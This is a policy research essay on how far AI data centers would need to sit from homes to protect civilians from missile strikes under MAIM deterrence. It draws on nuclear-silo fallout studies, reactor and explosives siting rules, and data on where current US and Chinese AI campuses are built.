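The Soviet Union faced the same problem. Studies the Office drew on estimated that an American attack on Soviet silos would kill up to 4 percent of the Soviet population. An unpublished government analysis estimated 6 million to 27.7 million deaths if few people in the cities found shelter.

Philippe and his colleagues used much better weather data than the earlier studies. They simulated the same attack on each day of 2021, followed the fallout for 48 hours, and combined the radiation over four days with data on where people live and how tall their buildings are. An attack on 1 July would have killed 340,000 people and an attack on 2 December 4.6 million, with an average of 1.4 million over the year. These totals are lower than most of the earlier ones partly because their simulated attack had about a third of the explosive power that Daugherty and colleagues assumed.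 The 2023 figures also leave out later cancers, which the 1986 study counted. Neither study included deaths from hunger or the collapse of medical care.

Building the silos in empty country protected people from blast. Daugherty and colleagues estimated that blast and fire would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people in an attack on about 1,000 silos, and 4.2 to 6.7 million in an attack on 34 bomber and tanker bases. The bases would receive far fewer warheads, but many of them were next to cities. Fallout would undo most of the silos' advantage. It would cause more than nine in ten of the deaths from the attack on them, including some several states away.

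This had little effect on policy for years. A later article by von Hippel's group, *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* in Scientific American, notes that nobody mentioned these deaths in the 1980 presidential campaign, although the vulnerability of American missiles was a political issue that year.

### Whether the neighbors agreed

When the Air Force built the Minuteman fields, it bought small plots and rights of way from farmers and ranchers, and could go to court to take the land if they refused. Gretchen Heefner's *The Missile Next Door* (2012) describes South Dakota landowners who organized mainly to get a better price. Few of them could have known how far fallout from an attack would travel, and people downwind in Iowa or Illinois had no part in the negotiation.

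The MX missile led to a fight over consent. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019) traces the search for a safer way to base missiles to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union was expanding its missile force and improving its accuracy. Under Jimmy Carter, the Air Force settled on a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The Soviet Union would not know which shelters held missiles, so it would have to attack all of them, using 9,200 warheads if it aimed two at each. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the fiscal 1981 budget, the cost of basing alone was put at up to $20 billion. Allen had described existing silos as a sponge, and the MX plan was designed to work the same way, since 4,400 of the 4,600 shelters would have existed only to absorb warheads.

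Ranchers objected to losing land and water, and the Western Shoshone objected because the plan would have used land they claimed under an 1863 treaty. Many people in Utah also remembered the fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada in the 1950s. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church came out against the plan, partly because one section of the population would bear a very disproportionate share of the deaths in an attack. Nevada's Senator Paul Laxalt, a close friend of Ronald Reagan, opposed it too. Reagan canceled the shelters that October.

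The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming. The silos were still vulnerable to attack, the problem that had prompted the search for another way to base the missiles. A region with powerful allies had refused the MX, and it went to one that had accepted missiles earlier.

The Sentinel missile, which is meant to replace the Minuteman, has reopened the question. In March 2023 the Air Force published an environmental study of the project that runs to more than 3,000 pages. According to Philippe, it covers the building work and the new communications towers but not what would happen if an enemy attacked the silos. He also faults it for leaving out accidents with the warheads. Leaving out an attack is hard to defend when the Air Force has cited the silos' value as targets as a reason to keep them. The Air Force may have considered an attack too unlikely,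 or an act of war outside the scope of such a study, but the omission left residents unable to comment on the largest danger.

Some people who live near the missile silos are on reservations. New Town, North Dakota, on the Fort Berthold reservation of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, has 14 silos within 20 miles. Watson's *Under the Nuclear Cloud* maps the silos and modeled fallout alongside American Indian reservations and the places where the Air Force held public hearings.

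Many local politicians want the missiles to stay. The bases bring jobs and federal money, and senators from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming have defended them for decades. That support is a form of consent, but it comes from the states that gain the jobs, and fallout from an attack would spread beyond them. The cost of replacing the missiles has risen sharply, mainly because of silos, launch centers and other infrastructure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

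### What a data center would absorb

The fallout studies are less discouraging for remote data centers if the attack is conventional, because conventional missiles produce no fallout. These missiles do their damage through blast and fire, and placing silos far from cities greatly reduced the danger to civilians from those effects.

The protection that distance gives civilians depends on the attacker having no reason to use nuclear weapons. Engineers had made missile silos strong enough to survive anything except warheads exploding at the surface, so an attacker would have targeted them with those. If a government buried an AI data center deeply enough to resist conventional weapons, a desperate rival might also turn to nuclear weapons, and the fallout would reach towns far away. The advice from Hendrycks and colleagues against fortifying data centers therefore helps protect civilians, a benefit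 they do not mention, in addition to its effect on deterrence.

The sponge argument for missile fields applies poorly to remote data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make it, but a defender of remote campuses might say the campuses would draw missiles away from cities. Disabling an unfortified data center takes perhaps a handful of missiles, while a missile field could absorb hundreds of nuclear warheads. The model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. Ten missiles for each of 40 sites would come to 400. That is a large number of long-range missiles for a country attacking across an ocean, and using them on data centers might spare some air bases. It is a much smaller burden for a neighbor with thousands of short-range missiles and drones.

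Missiles aimed at a data center might not otherwise have been aimed at a city. An enemy attacks silos to destroy the missiles before they launch, in a nuclear war that has begun or is about to begin. Under MAIM, a rival attacks a data center to stop a project, and without the project it might not fire at all. In that case, building the data center would put people nearby at risk of a missile attack they otherwise had no reason to expect.

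Rural communities that host data centers would take on risk to spare people in cities, much as the missile fields' neighbors did. The risk to each resident would be far smaller than near the silos, and a government could remove most of it by building where nobody lives close by, which the Air Force could not do for people downwind of its silos. The government would still owe the remaining neighbors an estimate, published before construction starts, of what an attack would do to them. The Sentinel study left out such an estimate.

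## Siting rules that keep hazardous plants away from people

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to build data centers in remote places but don't say how remote. Officials who license nuclear reactors and explosives stores have had to set distances, which they have been revising for more than seventy years. Their methods can help estimate how far a data center should be from homes, although they deal with accidents rather than attacks.

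### From one distance to three

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built its plutonium reactors on a remote reservation at Hanford, Washington, partly for secrecy and partly because a reactor might fail catastrophically. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, needed a rule for other sites. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed one in 1950. As histories of reactor safety usually give it, the radius of the area without residents depended only on the reactor's power:

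R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times the electricity it generates. For a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts, P is one million, whose square root is 1,000, so the radius is 10 miles. For a large modern reactor of about 3,000 thermal megawatts, the radius is about 17 miles.

The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area grows in proportion to the power, at about 200 acres per megawatt. The larger reactor would need about 940 square miles of empty land, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. The government could set aside that much for test reactors in the desert, but electricity companies wanted to build near their customers.

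The AEC began to look for a replacement in 1959. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee, wanted an area around each reactor "in which no one will reside". It would have allowed a smaller area beside a lake or the sea, or for an underground reactor. But it objected to putting numbers in a regulation because it thought nobody had reviewed the data critically enough. A notice now in the archive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, gives a similar reason and adds that fixed limits would be partly arbitrary.

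In 1962 the AEC issued a rule, known as Part 100, that limited radiation doses instead of fixing a distance. Applicants had to work out three distances for their own reactor:

- The exclusion area is the land next to the reactor, where the operator controls access and normally nobody lives. A person at its edge for any two hours after a severe accident must not receive more than 25 rem.
- The low-population zone surrounds the exclusion area. People may live there, but few enough that officials could evacuate or shelter them in time. A person at its outer edge must not receive more than 25 rem while the whole radioactive cloud passes.
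- The population-center distance runs from the reactor to the nearest dense settlement of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low-population zone.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed revision from July 2026, keeps the three distances. Applicants would have to measure to where people live, regardless of city limits. A dose of 25 rem is about an eighteenth of the dose that kills half the people who receive it. The NRC uses 25 rem only as a reference value for judging sites and doesn't regard it as an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

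The Atomic Energy Commission also published a method for the calculation. Applicants assumed that the core had melted and released all its noble gases, half its iodine and 1 percent of its solids into the containment building, which then leaked perhaps 0.1 percent of its contents a day. For a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts, the method gave an exclusion distance of about half a mile, a low-population zone reaching about 10 miles, and a minimum distance of 13 miles to the nearest population center. Thousands of people could therefore live within 10 miles of the reactor, an area the 1950 formula would have kept empty.

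The Commission described its results as "generally consistent with current siting practices". The numbers were therefore based partly on findings about radiation and partly on assumptions the Commission chose to fit the sites companies were already using.

### Containment in place of distance

The distances could shrink mainly because of the containment building, an airtight steel or concrete shell meant to hold whatever escapes from the reactor. In the early 1950s, General Electric's nuclear laboratory wanted to test a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, less than 20 miles from Schenectady. The builders enclosed it in a steel sphere 225 feet across instead of moving it to a desert.

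Later commercial plants included Consolidated Edison's first Indian Point reactor, built about 24 miles north of New York City with a thermal power of 585 megawatts. The 1950 formula would have required an uninhabited zone extending about 7.6 miles from the reactor, an area of more than 180 square miles, but the site covered 239 acres.

Nobody knew how far engineered safeguards could replace distance from cities. Under the early text of Part 100, in the NRC archive, experience with operating plants was to provide a firmer basis for weighing "engineered safeguards versus plant isolation". In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a much larger reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. It withdrew the plan just over a year later, after local opposition and doubts among the regulators. By 1966 the Commission's advisers had also realized that a melted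 core in a large reactor might break through the containment. Regulators then put more effort into emergency cooling, to keep the core from melting.

A government might keep its data centers in the suburbs and protect them with hardened roofs or bunkers, the nearest equivalent to a reactor's containment building. MAIM's proponents advise against this because a fortified data center, unlike a containment building, could make a rival think its owner was preparing to dominate the world. If governments follow that advice, distance is the main way to protect neighbors, much as it was for Teller's committee in 1950.

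Earth banks might be a partial exception. A bank around the campus would stop many fragments that fly outward at low angles but would leave the roofs exposed to missiles. It would protect the neighbors more than the chips, and a rival could see from satellite images that the buildings were still easy to destroy.

### Limits on density, and towns that grow

A site can be far from one city and still have many people living around it. The NRC's *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (Regulatory Guide 4.7) therefore also advises against sites where the population averages more than 500 people per square mile out to 20 miles. A site that meets this guideline could still have up to about 628,000 people within that distance.

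The NRC's latest revision of the guide, announced in the Federal Register (2024), adds another way to meet the guideline, intended for small and advanced reactors. Under this method, described in the earlier Federal Register notice of the draft, the applicant calculates how far from the plant a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident. The population density limit then applies only out to twice that distance. If the 1-rem distance is one mile, the limit allows about 6,300 people within two miles of the plant.

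Supporters of new reactors had asked for this kind of change. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that the NRC has been slow to replace density restrictions written for large water-cooled reactors. The Institute advocates for nuclear power, but the complaint has some merit, since a reactor with a hundredth of the radioactive material does not need as large an unpopulated area around it.

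The 2026 proposal would go further by letting an applicant build in a denser area if it shows that the benefits to society justify the risks, though the NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas. The NRC's examples of relevant factors include better access to skilled labor, shorter transmission lines and the reuse of a retired fossil-fuel plant. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the public had until August 31 to comment. The NRC has not yet written guidance on comparing the risks and benefits, so it is hard to say how many reactors the change would bring closer to cities.

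All these rules mainly govern where a plant is built, and people can move nearby afterwards. The NRC controls what the operator does in the exclusion area, while local governments decide who may build houses beyond it. In 2011 the Associated Press found that the population within 10 miles of some American plants had grown as much as four and a half times since 1980. Roads, jobs and tax revenue from the plant can attract residents.

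Under the NRC's proposal, a company could hold an early approval of a reactor site indefinitely, but if more than 20 years had passed since the last update, an applicant would have to recheck the number of people nearby before using it. This check helps only before construction. If the population grows around a running plant, regulators can improve the evacuation plan or, in an extreme case, close the plant, but they can't easily relocate the residents.

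A data center would have the same problem, perhaps sooner, because the power line and water main built for it also make the surrounding land easier to develop. The surest remedy is for the owner to buy that land or pay its owners to accept a permanent ban on houses. The Air Force bought easements around its Minuteman silos that forbid inhabited buildings within about 1,200 feet. Those easements protect farmers from a missile accident, but not from a nuclear attack.

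### Safety distances for explosives

Rules for storing explosives are a closer match for the danger from a conventional missile, because they deal with blast and flying fragments instead of radiation. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the American nuclear weapons plants, defines "inhabited-building distance" as the minimum distance permitted between explosives and inhabited buildings, site boundaries, main power stations and other vital facilities (*Inhabited-Building Distance*, 2005).

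The distance grows with the cube root of the explosive weight:

D = Z × ∛W

An explosion's energy spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of distance, so eight times as much explosive produces the same blast pressure at only twice the distance. The required distance in meters is therefore a factor, Z, times the cube root of the explosive's weight in kilograms. Z depends on what the rule is protecting. vCalc's *Blast Scaling Constant of Proportionality(Z)*, a page on a calculator website, gives 14.8 for a public road, 22.2 for ordinary inhabited buildings and 44.4 for vulnerable ones, which may include schools, hospitals and office towers with a lot of glass. NATO countries use factors of this kind.

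| Explosive weight | Distance to ordinary homes | Distance to vulnerable buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, about the warhead of a long-range attack drone | 82 m | 164 m |
| 500 kg, a typical missile warhead | 176 m | 352 m |
| 5,000 kg, ten such warheads exploding together | 380 m | 759 m |
| 1 megaton of TNT | 22 km | 44 km |

At these distances the risk of death is low, but the rules still allow for broken windows, moderate damage to houses, and some injuries from glass. Fragments can fly much farther than the blast does harm, so regulators also set minimum distances, which matter most for small quantities of explosives. Under a DOE (1996) standard, a number in front of a munition's hazard class gives the minimum separation in hundreds of feet, so 18 means 1,800 feet, or about 550 meters.

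The 2013 explosion at a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people after the town had ignored such distances. The plant opened in 1962 among open fields, but the town spread toward it, and by 2013 an apartment building, a nursing home and a school stood within a few hundred meters. About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated with the force of roughly ten tons of TNT. For ten metric tons, the formula gives a distance of 478 meters to ordinary homes and twice that to the nursing home, which was about 200 meters away. Explosives rules did not apply to the plant because it stored the material as fertilizer.

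### How far is far enough for a data center

The explosives formula suggests that a few hundred meters would protect most neighbors from a conventional strike if every missile hit its target. The larger distances account for missiles that miss.

Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half the missiles land. If that radius is C, and the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share that lands more than r from the target is:

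(½)^((r/C)²)

Suppose C is 500 meters, which would be poor for a modern missile but not for an old one. One missile in 16 would then land more than 1,000 meters from the target, and one in 512 more than 1,500 meters. If an attacker fired ten, there would be about a 2 percent chance of at least one landing beyond 1,500 meters. Adding about 200 meters for the blast from a 500-kilogram warhead brings the distance to 1.7 kilometers. For a missile with a C of 10 meters, the distance depends almost entirely on the blast and fragments.

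This arithmetic leaves out smoke from burning diesel and batteries, debris from missiles that air defenses hit, and missiles whose guidance fails completely, which can come down almost anywhere. For a conventional attack, a reasonable separation distance ranges from several hundred meters against accurate weapons to perhaps two or three kilometers against inaccurate ones. No experiment with data centers supports these figures.

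A planner would need to measure the distance from the outermost building or power unit. A campus 1.5 kilometers square and a clear strip 2 kilometers wide around it would together cover about 27 square kilometers, or 6,600 acres. That is a lot of land at the edge of a city but not in West Texas. At the 500 people per square mile that the reactor guideline accepts, nearly 5,000 people would live in the strip. An empty strip would therefore suit a data center better than a limit on average density across a large circle.

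The other two reactor zones would be less useful. The low-population zone depends on officials having time to move people, as they usually would while a reactor accident develops. There might be days of threats before a strike on a data center, and an attacker that wanted to destroy only the chips could announce a time. But a surprise attack would leave minutes at most, so a government should plan as if nearby residents will not have been evacuated.

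A reactor on the campus would considerably increase the distance needed. The NRC's method assumes a containment building that leaks slowly, but a missile might make a hole in it. The NRC's proposal would create a lighter regulatory track for reactors that would expose a person at the edge of the exclusion area to less than 25 rem even with no safety systems working. That assumption is closer to the conditions after an attack. But an explosion could scatter fuel in ways that an accident calculation does not include, and a small reactor that meets the standard for a suburb may still endanger people nearby if a foreign government wants to destroy the data center beside it.

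The distances needed to protect people from a nuclear strike are far larger. The explosives formula gives 22 kilometers for one megaton, but it is a crude guide at that scale because it wasn't designed for nuclear weapons. A one-megaton air burst would wreck most houses within seven kilometers, but a buffer of that size would give less protection, since people outside it would still suffer burns and injuries. A government could still choose remote sites with these distances in mind, but no practical buffer would protect everyone from fallout.

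### Accidents and enemies

A reactor regulator assumes an accident and works out how far away people have to be. The NRC applies its siting doses to accidents of "exceedingly low probability". Location can affect that probability a little, for instance through earthquakes or floods, which the siting rules cover separately. But having few people nearby does not make a meltdown more likely, so the regulator can choose the distance and treat the chance of an accident as fixed.

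An enemy can take the surroundings into account, so a distance that is right for a given missile does not settle whether the residents, or anyone else, are safer overall. Weapon size is less of a worry, because greater distance from houses gives an attacker that only wants to disable the data center no reason to use a bigger warhead. The explosives method should therefore still give a fair estimate of the harm from each strike.

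American regulators have considered the risk of enemy attack on reactors and chosen not to write siting or design rules for it. In the 1960s Florida Power & Light planned two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, and an opponent, Paul Siegel, argued that the company should have to show that the plant could withstand an attack from Cuba. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule that reactor applicants need not protect their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States. It reasoned that nobody could predict such attacks the way they could analyze accidents, and that defending the country was the job of the armed forces. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968, and it is still in force.

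The AEC's reasons would apply to data centers too, and a company could fairly say that it should not have to pay for protection against a foreign army. But Cuba had no special reason to destroy the reactors at Turkey Point, which were built to produce electricity. Under MAIM, the data center itself is the reason for the attack, and the government knows this when it approves the site.

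## Where large AI data centers are built and what remoteness costs

A strip of empty land two or three kilometers wide would protect a data center's neighbors from most conventional strikes, but most American data centers stand too close to homes to have one. In the fullest count, *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (2026), Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues at New York University compared census maps with a list of 4,283 data centers from Data Center Map, a commercial directory. They found 97.5 percent of them in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary of the study by NYU's Tandon engineering school, reports that five metropolitan areas hold nearly a third of the total and that the Washington, D.C., area alone has 610.

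The summary's conclusion that "the cloud lives downtown" goes too far, because metropolitan and micropolitan areas can include a great deal of farmland. Both are groups of whole counties, with an urban core of at least 50,000 people in a metropolitan area and 10,000 to 50,000 in a micropolitan one. The study's supplement uses a stricter measure, the Census Bureau's "urban areas", which are densely settled places with at least 5,000 people or 2,000 homes. By that measure, 73.5 percent of the data centers are inside an urban area, and 92.9 percent are inside or within 5 kilometers of one. About 300 facilities lie farther out.

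The study also counts a small server building and a giant campus as one facility each. In its figures for Louisiana, the average data center has a capacity of 306 megawatts and the median only about 4, because a few very large sites raise the average. The count is good evidence of where data centers are, but much weaker evidence of where AI computing is.

### The largest AI campuses

Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them American, using satellite images, permits and company filings. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power their computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

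The table gives Epoch AI's figures for four American campuses and one Chinese one. The American populations are from the 2020 census.

| Campus | IT power, late 2026 | Planned IT power | Time from clearing land to first working chips | Nearest places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946–1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 | 8 months | Inside Memphis (633,000 people) |
| Anthropic-Amazon, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 | 16 months | New Carlisle (1,900); South Bend (103,000), about 15 miles away |
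| Stargate, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | 16 months | Abilene (125,000) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | None yet | 1,632 MW in 2028 | About 36 months (forecast) | Rayville and Delhi (each under 4,000); Monroe (48,000), about 30 miles away |
| VNET, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 700 MW in 2027 | 15 months | Ulanqab (under 2 million) |

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 2 in the Whitehaven area of Memphis. According to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*, the site consists of an old warehouse and about 100 acres beside it. At Memphis's average population density, about 14,000 people would live within 2 kilometers, but the true number could be quite different because the campus is on industrial land near the state line. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows why a developer would accept such a site. SpaceXAI started with an existing building, put gas turbines across the border in Mississippi,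 and had its first chips running within eight months.

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic on 1,200 acres of former farmland, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). New Carlisle is a small town, but its county belongs to the South Bend metropolitan area, so a campus that its developer considers rural counts as metropolitan under the definition Ancona and colleagues used. This difference in definition probably explains part of the gap between their result and Vogt and Kollars's estimate that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that the campus will expand onto adjoining land and nearly double in power by early 2028.

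The Stargate campus is in Abilene, a city of 125,000. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the campus reached 824 megawatts when the last two of its eight buildings opened in November. An earlier estimate by researchers at Maryland and Sandia was 295 megawatts.

Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* places it on a 2,250-acre former farm. The state acquired much of that land in 2006, hoping to attract a car factory, so it had chosen the site for heavy industry before people discussed data centers as wartime targets.

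Some of the next campuses would be in even less populated areas. SpaceX has confirmed that it wants to build a campus of up to 6 gigawatts in Cochise County, Arizona, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists a planned 2-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, just across the county line from Abilene. But the largest planned campus on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is next to Racine, a city of about 78,000 people.

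### China's move west

The Chinese government has been moving computing away from the country's largest cities since 2022, under a policy called "Data in the East, Computing in the West". The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that more than half of China's planned data-center capacity is now in the north and northwest. Eastern cities are to keep work that cannot tolerate delay, such as computing for self-driving cars, while storage and model training go west. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is about 350 kilometers from Beijing. Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have built computing infrastructure there, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

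Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes one of the campuses, where the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. VNET runs the campus and has said that it is used to train large language models. Chinese sites are still much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

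The policy shows that a government can steer much of its new computing hundreds of kilometers inland within a few years, but the new sites are not necessarily far from people. The Star's reporter found a cluster of data centers under construction on the eastern edge of Ulanqab, where stalls were selling lunch to workers at a busy intersection. A strike there would spare Beijing but could still hit Ulanqab.

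### What ties data centers to cities

Ancona and colleagues tested which features of 910 metropolitan and micropolitan areas are associated with having more data centers. In their model, raising the capacity of local power plants by one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas typically differ, multiplies the expected number of data centers by about 3.8 (e^1.324, where 1.324 is the model's coefficient). The same increase in information technology jobs multiplies the expected number by about 2.1, and in broadband quality by 1.6. Areas with many natural disasters have fewer data centers. State tax breaks had a small effect, and water shortages had no measurable effect.

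The ranking is less firm than the summary suggests. When Ancona and colleagues compared counties instead, broadband had the larger effect, multiplying the number of data centers by about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for power capacity. They adjusted jobs and energy spending for population but do not seem to have adjusted power capacity, and large cities tend to have large power plants. Part of the apparent effect of power capacity may therefore be due to city size.

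Still, the result fits how developers behave. A site needs a strong grid connection or its own power plant, fiber-optic lines, water or another means of cooling, and electricians and technicians who live within driving distance. Cities and their industrial outskirts already have these things. Closed coal plants have some of them too, so developers are interested in the sites. The plants were often some way from housing, so reusing them could save a developer part of the cost of building far from a city. But Kassir, a policy researcher at Caltech, cautions in *A Question of Fit* (2026) that an old site's transmission lines may be too weak, its substation obsolete and its land contaminated.

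Delay also ties data centers to cities, though much more for some work than for other work. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a request from Beijing to Ulanqab and back spends at least 3.5 milliseconds on the way. A bank's trading system may not tolerate that, but a chatbot user would not notice it, because chatbots often take several tenths of a second to begin an answer. Data centers that rent space to other companies are built near customers in finance, healthcare and technology, according to a guest column in EnergyCapital. Every American metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one such data center.

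Training tolerates distance from users better than other AI work, because no user is waiting for a response. The chips have to be close together, but the campus mainly takes in training data and sends out finished models. A long-distance line carrying 100 gigabits per second could deliver the 810-gigabyte Llama model from Scher and Thiergart's example in just over a minute. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that some reasoning tasks, in which a model works through a problem before answering, also tolerate the delay that distance adds.

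### Why developers are turning to rural land

American developers have lately taken more interest in unincorporated land, which lies outside city limits and under county authority. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers target rural territory to bypass city construction bans* explains that building there frees them from city council votes, rezoning and land-use reviews. Many towns have passed moratoriums on data centers, and some have banned them permanently. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned any further ones. Connecting to power and water usually costs more farther out, but developers seem willing to pay that to get approval sooner.

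Kassir also thinks speed governs these decisions. The wait for a grid connection can take years, and she writes that shortening it may be worth more to a developer than any tax break. Cheap land and favorable laws help too. Louisiana rewrote its zoning laws and exempted new data centers from sales tax to win Hyperion, according to Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta's New Data Center Promises Growth*. Ancona and colleagues found no link between land prices and the number of data centers in a county, but most of the facilities they counted need far less land than Hyperion.

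None of these accounts mentions the risk of attack as a reason for building in the countryside. In China, officials and companies cite cheap renewable power, cool weather and space. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, quotes a claim that data centers in Ulanqab save 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year on electricity compared with data centers of the same scale in other cities. The Chinese government moved industry inland for fear of war in the "Third Front" campaign that began in 1964, so planners may have considered the danger this time without saying so, but there is no public evidence that they did.

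The commercial trend could also reverse. Porfiri, who leads the NYU group, argues in *The Data Center Treasure Hunt* that rural grids are unlikely to support such large, constant loads, and he expects growth to stay in and around cities. His forecast to 2050 is based on population, so it assumes that data centers will continue to be built near people. Hyperion and the Arizona plan suggest that a company able to pay for its own power plants can build elsewhere.

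### The people asked to host them

Rural residents disagree about whether they want these campuses. In Richland Parish, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* quotes the head of the local chamber of commerce, who sees more business and a reason for young people to stay. The agency expects 7,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent ones, and says extra sales tax revenue has already paid for record supplements to teachers' salaries. The agency recruited Meta, so it has reason to stress the benefits. A farmer who spoke to the Sierra Club was not worried about the water supply, although the club's article warns that the campus could strain an aging power grid.

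Others have refused, including a Kentucky farming family that turned down $26 million for 600 acres, about seven times the usual price in the area. In Tucker County, West Virginia, residents are fighting a data center and power plant that Fundamental Data wants to build between two small towns. *I Stood in Data Center Alley*, an essay on the advocacy site Inequality.org, describes the developer as a shell company and quotes a local organizer who would rather see the old mining land restored. Tom's Hardware reports that 47 percent of Americans oppose a data center in their own neighborhood.

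The residents in these accounts worry about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland, but none mentions the possibility of a missile attack. They may never have heard of it, since developers often withhold basic facts. Kassir describes nondisclosure agreements and hidden ownership that keep residents uninformed until officials have made the main decisions. The chance of an attack under MAIM depends on who will use the chips and for what, so residents who cannot learn the tenant's name cannot judge it. Kassir also finds that a community loses most of its bargaining power once it has approved a project. To get informed consent to this risk, a government would have to require disclosure before the vote.

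Building far from cities doesn't protect the workers at the site. At its peak, Hyperion's construction workforce would be larger than the populations of Rayville and Delhi combined. Developers usually open a campus in stages, as OpenAI's partners did at Abilene, so a rival's attack on working chips could kill workers constructing the building next door. At an isolated site, these workers might account for most of the deaths.

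### What could move, and at what price

Training would be the easiest work to move farther from people. Much of the work of serving chatbots could move too, but payment systems, trading and other services that need immediate responses would mostly have to stay near their users. Building new campuses in remote places would be much easier than moving existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31 billion and that the New Carlisle campus has cost $39 billion so far. Owners replace chips every few years and could install the new ones elsewhere, but they would leave behind the buildings, substations and cooling equipment.

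Empty land is cheap compared with the data center itself. A strip 2 kilometers wide around a square campus of Hyperion's 2,250 acres would cover about 9,000 more acres. The Kentucky offer implies a normal price there of about $6,200 an acre, at which the strip would cost $56 million. At the full price the family refused, it would cost about $390 million, which is still well under 1 percent of Epoch AI's $61.8 billion estimate of Hyperion's cost. Prices in Louisiana will differ, and some owners would refuse to sell, but an agreement not to build houses would cost less than buying the land.

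Power is a larger expense. Blackridge Research puts the cost of Hyperion's energy infrastructure at more than $5 billion to $6 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of the campus. Remoteness accounts for only part of this, because a campus drawing 1.6 gigawatts would probably need new power plants even if it were near a city.

Delay may deter developers more than either cost. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) forecasts that the first phase will open in January 2028, three years after Meta began clearing land, while chips at Memphis were running after eight months. But Hyperion's first phase is very large. The campus's power divided by its construction time is about 45 megawatts a month, compared with 32 for New Carlisle, 28 for Abilene and 61 for Memphis. Hyperion's figure depends on a forecast, and four campuses are too few to prove much, but the figures suggest that a remote site delays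 a company's first chips without slowing construction much overall. A company in a close race may still be unwilling to wait.

Developers could find a few kilometers of empty land much closer to a city than Richland Parish. A data center built near an existing substation, but 3 kilometers from the nearest houses, would keep most of the advantages of the area's grid and workforce. Chinese officials could require this distance more easily than American ones, because China already requires national approval for large data centers before construction starts. In the United States, city and county governments make most of these decisions, and a county that wants tax revenue has little reason to reject a developer over a national defense risk.

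Even a strict rule for new sites would take years to have much effect. The data centers in Memphis, New Carlisle and Abilene are on course for a combined 4.3 gigawatts by 2028, more than two and a half times what Epoch AI expects at Hyperion. Unless the rule also covered expansions, their owners could keep adding chips there.

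## Civilian services lost when data centers were struck in 2026

In 2026, armed forces struck data centers in the United States and Israel's war with Iran and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These strikes are the best evidence so far on whether building data centers far from cities protects civilians. Almost no deaths or injuries were reported at the sites, whether in capital cities or small towns. Most of the harm came from the loss of services such as payments, internet access, ticket sales and stored records, and many of the people affected lived hundreds of kilometers from the damaged building.

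Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN article from August, reports that Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russian attacks since 23 September had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. Counts for Russia in October vary between five and six sites.

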